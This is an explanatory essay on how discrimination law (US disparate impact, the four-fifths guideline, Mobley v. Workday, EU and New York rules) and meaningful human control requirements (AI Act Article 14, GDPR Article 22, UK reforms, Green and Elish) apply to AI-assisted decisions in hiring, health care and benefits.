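Selection rates matter in hiring because American discrimination law compares them. The law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer tells a screening tool to mark women down. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that applies to everyone excludes far more of one group, even if the employer didn't intend it to. A minimum height, for example, excludes far more women than men, so it is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. Disparate impact is usually the more natural claim when an employer uses a language model, because the employer seldom knows how the model weighs a career gap.

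The main federal statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither had much to do with performance in the job. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a case:

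1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted guidelines on the first step. Under these guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact (EEOC, 2024). If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, women's selection rate is 0.6 of men's, below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold.

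The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. The last column below gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the tool treated both sexes alike.

| Men advanced | Women advanced | Ratio | Four-fifths guideline | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | Fails | About 65% |
| 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 | Fails | Under 1% |
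| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.9 | Passes | Practically zero |

The first employer has probably done nothing wrong, while the third has a real disparity that denied about 500 women an interview. The regulation makes exceptions for both. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* gives the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%). The ratio is 0.75, but if one more Black applicant had been hired instead of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies would not act on such numbers unless the pattern continued. They still preferred the ratio to a test of statistical significance, because even a large real difference is often not statistically significant in a small sample.

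Large employers need both checks. A language model can screen tens of thousands of applications, so small differences in rates can affect many people and are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why a passing ratio is not proof of legality

The agencies describe the guideline as a rule of thumb, not a legal definition. In one of their hypothetical examples, a ban on hiring anyone with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.94 is well above the guideline's threshold. The agencies would still treat the ban as having an adverse impact, because Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

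Passing ratios for sex and race can also hide a low selection rate for a subgroup. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a tool advances 40 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. The ratio is 0.89 both for women compared with men and for Black applicants compared with white applicants. Black women, however, advance at only 0.6 times the rate of white women or Black men. The original guidance did not require employers to make this comparison, although the EEOC's later guidance on hiring software, *Select Issues* (2023), treated combinations such as Asian women as protected.

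Employers also have to decide which stage to measure. The agencies usually look at the whole hiring process first, so a biased screening tool might escape attention if later interviews balance the final result. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is no defence to claims by people whom a discriminatory test excluded.

Failing the guideline doesn't prove that a tool is illegal either. If 60% of the men and 30% of the women who apply for a welding job hold the necessary certificate, a tool that checks certificates perfectly will have a ratio of 0.5. The employer should still win at the second step, because a welder needs the certificate. A tool that chose applicants at random would pass the guideline but be useless. The ratio measures something close to equal selection rates, one of the definitions in the previous section, and doesn't measure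 whether the tool chose the right people.

### The federal government's retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), this liability violates the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment because it requires employers to rebalance outcomes by race. In reply, *Trump's Executive Order*, from the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, calls this a fundamental misunderstanding of the law. It notes that the executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and pushed them to ask courts to lift court orders the agencies had already won.

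The EEOC then stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The commission's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected, pointing out that employers were using more AI tools, which can contain "inherent biases". The agency also deleted its 2023 guidance on hiring software.

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII was unconstitutional. It would keep disparate impact but limit it to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would let an employer satisfy the second step of a disparate-impact case by showing that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. If courts extended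 that presumption to language models, they would presume that a model is job-related even if nobody had ever compared its output with actual job performance.

In July, the EEOC also proposed ending the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workforce (EEOC, 2026). In October, it voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent its withdrawal of the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review. The National Law Review says that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December. The withdrawal would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines.

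Title VII still applies. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases in court. In practice, bringing those cases falls more to rejected applicants, who each see only their own rejection, whereas a federal investigator could demand the records of thousands. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* observes that ending the annual reports would make statistical evidence harder to find, including for employers who want to defend themselves.

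### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important private case about hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of personnel systems, rather than the employers that had rejected him. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He claimed that Workday's screening tools had a disparate impact by race, disability and age. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, three other named plaintiffs have since joined him.

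Discrimination statutes mainly bind employers, so Mobley first had to show that they could apply to a software supplier. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could plausibly be the employers' agent because they had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* says that this ruling depended heavily on how much the AI decided on its own. On that reasoning, a supplier would be fairly safe if its product only stored applications, but not if it rejected people before any recruiter had seen them.

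The EEOC supported the agent theory at the time. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a guide by a firm that defends employers, says that the theory could greatly expand AI suppliers' liability and that the judge wanted to avoid loopholes. Her concern is justified because the supplier knows how the tool works and can see results from many employers, while each employer sees only its own applicants. The EEOC's 2023 guidance said that employers could also be liable, even if a supplier had wrongly assured them that its tool was fair.

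In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can choose to join. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that she found the alleged use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants to be a common policy. Workday can challenge that finding after both sides exchange evidence. It may argue, for instance, that customers set up the software so differently that their applicants did not face the same practice.

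Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute protects employees but not job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken this view. Judge Lin's order of 6 March let the age discrimination claim continue. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought some coverage had exaggerated the order and summarised its effect as "not much, carry on".

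Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), a list of rulings in the case, records two more defeats for Workday. On 22 June the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law, and on 6 July she refused to let the company appeal immediately on the age question. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

The age claim has limited value as a precedent for two reasons. The 1978 guidelines expressly exclude age discrimination, so the four-fifths guideline does not apply to it. The Office of Legal Counsel also left age out of its opinion, because courts apply less strict constitutional scrutiny to age classifications than to racial ones. The claim could therefore succeed even if courts later adopted the department's narrow reading of Title VII, but its success would not settle how to judge racial disparities.

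### Health care, Colorado and New York City

Hospitals have a separate duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule by the Department of Health and Human Services applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both paper flowcharts and language models. From May 2025, hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination each one poses.

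The rule does not set a maximum gap between groups. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and on what the developer told it. The duty to look for inputs also suits older risk calculators better than language models, because a hospital can find and remove a calculator's field for race, but a language model can pick up a patient's race from a doctor's notes. A hospital would learn more about a language model from the identity-swapping tests described earlier.

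Colorado went further in 2024 with a law requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The duty never took effect, because the state postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then replaced it on 14 May 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about consumers. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that it drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

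Colorado's new law mostly gives people a right to know. Companies must give notice that they use such a tool and provide information after an adverse outcome. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) defines an adverse outcome as a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or gives them materially worse terms. An applicant who learns that software helped to reject her would still have to prove discrimination under older law. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but that depends on the state's attorney general finishing the detailed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could also delay the start.

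Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool and publish its selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combined figures would reveal the problem affecting Black women in the earlier example. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

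Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers without a published audit may still have complied, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has wrongly decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

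Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department also relied largely on complaints, but candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them about it.

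### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law makes a similar distinction under different names. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Protection varies by field. For example, EU employment law covers all these characteristics, but EU law on goods and services covers only sex and ethnic origin.

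"Particular disadvantage" has no numerical definition, and judges can disagree about the same figures. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men met it, but added that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found the gap large enough but upheld the rule because the government had justified it.

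The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone suffers a disadvantage, so a provider could breach them without anyone having to show harm. Providers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. For hiring systems, these duties apply from December 2027.

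Representative data do not guarantee equal results, because medical records can preserve doctors' past bias. Providers that rent a language model from another company also cannot inspect the text it was trained on. They can still test the finished product on each group, which is probably more useful than checking the data.

To run that test, a provider needs to know who belongs to which group. EU data protection law normally forbids companies from processing information about ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems when they strictly needed the data to detect and correct bias. They had to restrict access to the data, delete the data once they had corrected the bias, and show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. The 2026 amendment widened the exception to deployers and to AI systems outside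 the high-risk category. A hospital that deploys a tool can therefore check it for bias on its own patients, who may differ from those in the provider's data.

Europe is making it easier to collect the information needed to find disparities, while the EEOC proposes to stop collecting it. The AI Act does not specify how large a disparity may be. A provider that finds its tool advances 50% of one group and 42% of another must decide for itself whether that is a bias it needs to correct, much as it decides which residual risks are acceptable.

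### Can correcting a disparity be discrimination?

Suppose an employer finds that its screening tool has a ratio of 0.6 for Black applicants. If it changes the tool to raise that ratio, some white applicants who would have advanced no longer will. The Office of Legal Counsel regards this as the central defect of disparate-impact law, because fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, even a change that never mentions race is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, since it harms the group that the employer has "balanced down".

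The department relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam, then threw out the results because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled against the city. It held that an employer may take such a step because of race only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. The Court did not decide whether a well-founded fear of liability would justify the step under the Constitution.

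Defenders of disparate-impact law reply that timing matters. New Haven's firefighters had already studied for the exam and passed it. *Ricci* allows employers to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The EEOC's 2023 guidance also let employers change a tool during development. It added that developers often produce several algorithms of similar quality, and that an employer might be liable for rejecting a less discriminatory one.

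The law also limits how an employer may correct a racial disparity. The 1991 statute expressly forbids different cut-offs by race, such as advancing Black applicants who score 60 but requiring white applicants to score 70. An employer might instead stop its tool from penalising career gaps after finding that they do not predict performance. This change benefits every applicant with a gap, whatever their race, and gives the employer a better tool. It does not seem to wrong anyone, even if the employer discovered the problem by comparing racial groups.

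Another reply relies on the department's own view that an employer may be liable for refusing an equally effective practice with less disparate impact, because the refusal suggests a hidden motive. An employer must therefore be free to adopt that practice, and it can hardly identify the practice without comparing its effects on each group. This reply covers only alternatives that work equally well. If the fairer model predicts performance slightly worse, the department would let the employer keep the other one, and an employer that gave up accuracy to improve its ratio would take a greater legal risk.

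That risk has grown. The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defence. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.6 may now fear a lawsuit from one group if it does nothing and from another if it acts. Some employers may decide it is safer not to measure at all, which would leave any disparity undetected and in place.

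### Fixed thresholds and open standards

A fixed threshold is easy to use. A small employer can calculate an impact ratio with a calculator, a supplier can write the threshold into a contract, and a regulator can apply it to 100 companies and compare them. Without a threshold, an engineer who has to choose between two models within days cannot wait for a court to decide whether a gap is too large. In *Seymour-Smith*, senior judges still disagreed after years of litigation about whether an impact ratio of 0.89 showed a large gap.

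The argument against treating a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 as a guarantee of legality is that people aim for the threshold. A supplier could adjust its tool until the ratio reached 0.81 and stop there. With 10,000 applicants in each group and a selection rate of 50% in the higher group, 950 fewer people would still be selected from the lower group. The supplier could also raise the ratio by advancing more people at the first stage and leaving the real selection until later. If a tool advances 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, yet women are four times as likely to be rejected.

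A single number also cannot suit every use. A heart clinic, for example, has more reason to compare miss rates than selection rates. Open standards such as "reasonable efforts" and "particular disadvantage" can be adapted to each use, but they leave the first decision to an organisation that has paid for the tool and wants to use it. The person affected can challenge that decision only if she finds out about it and can afford to sue.

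The 1978 guidelines treat a poor ratio as a reason to investigate, but allow investigation even when the ratio is good. This compromise still seems sensible, but it works only if someone is required to investigate. New York City makes employers publish the ratio but doesn't require them to explain a bad one, and the EEOC has stopped investigating the disparities that its own guideline was meant to flag. A stronger rule would require the deployer to choose its fairness measure and limit before testing, publish both with the results for each group, and justify any gap above the limit to an outside body. A clinic and an employer could still choose differently, but it would be harder for either to pick a convenient measure after seeing the results.

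## What meaningful human control requires

Some people will still get a wrong decision even when there are limits on errors and on gaps between groups. Lawmakers often respond by requiring a human somewhere in the process, but a person can sign off on a decision without really influencing it. "Meaningful human control" is meant to distinguish oversight that works from this kind of sign-off.

### From weapons to benefits offices

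The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British group that campaigns for legal controls on weapons, argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks. The UK government said its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 (2015) later said the government's position seemed compatible with the group's principle, but that control had to mean more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

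Other people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, points out that the phrase might then mean control over a whole weapon system, its critical functions or each attack, and asks people who use it to say which. The same confusion can arise in hospitals, where managers may control whether staff use a triage chatbot while nobody controls what it tells a particular patient.

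Veluwenkamp (2022) writes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the term is now common in many other fields. It is supposed to describe control that avoids responsibility gaps, where no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. The civilian worry is older than the phrase, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing.

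### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven base their theory on "guidance control", a concept from the debate about free will. On this view, people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise, as long as it came from their own decision-making and that decision-making responds to reasons. The two philosophers extend the idea to systems of people and machines, and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

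The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to read case files and recommend whose payments to stop. The office wants to stop paying people who no longer qualify, and a missed appointment is some evidence that a claimant doesn't. But one file includes a letter showing that the claimant missed her appointment because she was in hospital. If the model gives the same recommendation with or without the letter, it fails the tracking condition.

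The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one human who helped design or operate the system. That person must understand what the system can do, how it may affect others, and that others can fairly hold them responsible for those effects. A manager who signed the contract without learning that the model ignores hospital letters would not qualify.

A system can meet one condition and fail the other. A well-tested model might respond properly to hospital stays even though nobody in the office understands it or accepts responsibility for it. A manager might also accept full responsibility for a model that she knows does not account for hospital stays.

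Neither condition requires a human to approve each output. People can exercise control through how they design a system and restrict its use. Pressing a button does not necessarily give someone control. The theory is harder to apply when people disagree about which reasons are relevant. For example, an official and a claimant may disagree in good faith about when a payment should stop, and the system cannot follow both.

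*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the theory into four properties that designers can work towards. The right-hand column applies them to the benefits office.

| Property | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| People have defined the morally significant situations in which the system may operate | The model handles missed appointments but passes cases involving illness to an official |
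| The humans and the AI have suitable and compatible representations of the task and of each other | Officials know that the model reads letters but not notes of phone calls |
| Each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Managers do not blame a clerk for a setting that only the supplier can change |
| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Each stopped payment has a named official who knows that they answer for it |

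The requirement that responsibility match authority is the most useful addition. Without it, an office could try to satisfy the tracing condition by naming a well-informed employee who has no power to change anything.

### Approval, supervision, audit, explanation and liability

Organisations use several arrangements that people loosely call human control. Each gives somebody something valuable and can still leave a gap.

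| Arrangement | In the benefits office | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each output | A clerk confirms every stopped payment before it takes effect | Time or information to judge the case |
| Supervision with power to intervene | A supervisor watches a dashboard and can halt the system | Any sign of a single mistake among normal-looking cases |
| Audit after the fact | An inspector reads a sample of last month's files | A chance to prevent the harm |
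| Explanation | The claimant receives the reasons for the decision | Power to change it |
| Legal liability | The office compensates people whose payments it wrongly stopped | Anybody who could have noticed in time |

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging these arrangements, separately or together. An office could use all five and still fall short if nobody ever reads the hospital letters. Switching from one arrangement to another also changes who can do what. When Utah's prescription pilot goes from approval beforehand to review afterwards, doctors can no longer stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

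The law often requires both explanation and human control, so the two are easily confused. Rijo reports that in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. An organisation that relies on a trade secret must put that claim before the authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. An explanation might show the claimant that the office overlooked her hospital stay, but she still needs someone with the authority to restore her payments. A language model can also write a plausible explanation that does not describe how it produced its output.

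### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
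- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Overseers must be "enabled" to do these things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The provider must therefore make oversight possible, and a separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

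Article 14 calls for effective oversight, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. A provider can use its training material to warn officials about automation bias, but Article 14 sets no test of whether officials who have read the warning rely on the system any less.

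Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, according to a copy of the text from the German consultancy DATUREX. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article has no similar rule for a triage tool or a system that assesses benefit claims, although a mistake by either can be just as serious.

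### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027 at the earliest, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data and other sensitive information.

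The Dutch data protection authority enforced the article against Uber in August 2026. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports a fine of €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts with no human intervention. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Uber's software blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022, so they suddenly lost their income from the platform. Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

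Organisations could easily evade the word "solely" if any human involvement counted, because most involve a human somewhere. European and British regulators have therefore said that reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, explained in an early account of this guidance that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, and need the "authority and competence" to go against it. The Dutch authority also warned that time pressure or an unclear interface can affect the outcome, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*.

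The leading judgment is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender refused a loan to a German woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit information agency. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whether to lend.

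The court disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank counted as making a decision, because the applicant could not demand an account of the logic from SCHUFA and the bank generally did not have the information to give her one. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

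The same reasoning could apply to a company that supplies a hiring or benefits model, if its customers nearly always follow the model's recommendations. But the court did not say how strong the reliance has to be, and a high rate of agreement would not prove strong reliance, since careful clerks also agree with a good system almost every time.

PPC Land reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions for automated decisions. An organisation could meet these conditions even if a human could have made the decision instead. The proposal is separate from the amendment that delayed the AI Act. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text from member states appeared to drop the proposed change to Article 22.

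### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22, with effect from 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if an organisation takes it with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

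The Act puts the word "meaningful" into law, where regulators had previously used it only in guidance. It also gives organisations much more freedom to make decisions without human involvement. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), the ICO describes the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data. For example, a hospital that lets a system decide alone using health records needs either the patient's explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest.

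The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance, says a reviewer should assess every decision while the assessment can still affect the outcome. The reviewer should be able to influence the decision and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. Spot checks are not enough, because some decisions would go unchecked. Human involvement in the system's design does not count either, because design happens long before anybody makes a decision about a particular person.

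The draft distinguishes involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect and can make it a human decision, from intervention, which comes after an automated decision, when the affected person asks a human to look again. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets nearly the same standards for the second reviewer, who must also consider any new evidence from the person.

Employers often fail the involvement test without realising it. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, most employers said their tools only supported managers' decisions, but the regulator found evidence that the tools were making the decisions in practice. One case study describes a manager who can see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She studies the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections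 of red candidates as solely automated, so two applicants for the same job can have different legal rights depending on their scores.

The details could still change. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) gave expected dates of the summer for final guidance and 2027 for a statutory code, which courts must take into account. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The Act already sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is not entirely automated if a human had an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it, even if that person never used it.

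The three regimes expect similar things of a reviewer but leave different gaps.

| What the reviewer needs | AI Act | GDPR Article 22, as regulators interpret it | UK draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To disregard, override or stop the system | To go against the recommendation | To alter the decision |
| Competence | Competence and training | Competence to disagree | Training and qualifications to understand the system |
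| Information | The system's capacities and limits | Enough to weigh up and interpret the recommendation | The data and factors behind the decision |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, though the Dutch authority warns about time pressure | Review before the decision takes effect, but no minimum |

All three are weakest on time. A clerk who must clear 300 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, whatever her authority and training. A fixed minimum time per file would suit some files badly, but a regulator could ask the office to show how long its staff need to find the relevant facts and how long they get.

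### Three reviewers

A doctor who approves 250 prescription renewals in 25 minutes spends six seconds on each. She knows the drugs and has the authority to refuse. Six seconds may be enough to see that nothing has changed for a healthy patient who takes melatonin, but for the blood thinner apixaban, she needs to read the answers about bleeding and perhaps ask a question that the AI left out. One way to test her control is to add a recent bleed to the patient's history. If she still approves the renewal, her decisions are not tracking the patient's condition. She would still meet much of the tracing condition, because she understands the drugs and knows that she is responsible, and this makes it convenient for the company to blame her if a patient is harmed.

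When a lawyer's research tool cites a judgment in a database that her firm cannot open, she has no way to learn whether the judgment exists or supports her argument, even if she has the expertise and time to check it. She therefore has no control over whether the citation is correct, but she does control whether it goes into the brief, because she can always leave it out or look for another authority. Courts that penalise lawyers for filing unchecked citations are holding them responsible for something they could have prevented. A trainee whose firm ordered her to file the tool's draft unchanged would not have had that control.

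Suppose a clerk in the benefits office has the whole file, understands the rules and can overrule the model. Each override requires a form that takes 20 minutes, and her managers count overrides against her at her annual review. Agreeing takes one click. She has formal authority, but her decisions respond to the managers' targets and not to the claimant's circumstances. In its draft, the ICO asks for discretion as well as authority, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that the penalty has removed her discretion.

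The office has a legitimate reason to check overrides, because clerks make mistakes and can be prejudiced. It could ask for a two-line reason whether the clerk agrees or disagrees with the model, and check a sample of both. That would keep the scrutiny without making it easier to agree than to disagree.

### Green: oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when lawmakers are sincere. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies. He argues they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they cannot. The policies then give governments a reason to adopt flawed tools and let agencies and vendors avoid blame for the results.

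An agency might want to buy a fraud detection tool that often accuses honest families. If critics object, the agency may promise that an official will review every accusation. That promise could win approval even though the tool is no better and the officials have no reliable way to spot its mistakes. Without the promise, the agency might have to fix the tool or give it up.

Green warns against presenting even meaningful human involvement as an antidote to the harms of algorithms. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), from the Berkman Klein Center, quotes the op-ed in which he makes this argument. He would rely on institutions instead. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public would then review the case through a democratic process. *The EU AI Act looks to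 implement human oversight* also recommends this proposal.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that poor results under bad conditions do not show what well-supported reviewers could do. Experiments are needed to show how much better conditions help. Defenders can also point to the ICO's findings on recruitment. Employers used the presence of a manager as an excuse, as Green would predict, but the legal test let the regulator reject it. A rule that lets an authority dismiss a review as a rubber stamp is less likely to legitimise a bad system than one that only requires a human to be present. Such a rule still depends on somebody checking the reviews, and applicants seldom see how a manager reached a decision about them.

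Green's alternative also has problems. Officials can write justifications as mechanically as clerks approve files, and democratic review suits a welfare agency better than a private employer. But his demand for evidence beforehand seems right, and oversight rules could include it. An agency that relies on reviewers to make a tool acceptable should have to show how many of the tool's errors they catch, just as a developer has to test the tool.

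### Elish: the moral crumple zone

Human oversight can also protect a system at the expense of the person overseeing it. In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that in highly automated systems, the nearest human may absorb the blame. A newspaper column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, quotes Elish as saying that this "protects the integrity of the technological system". Her cases include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France jet, and the column adds the safety driver in one of Uber's self-driving cars.

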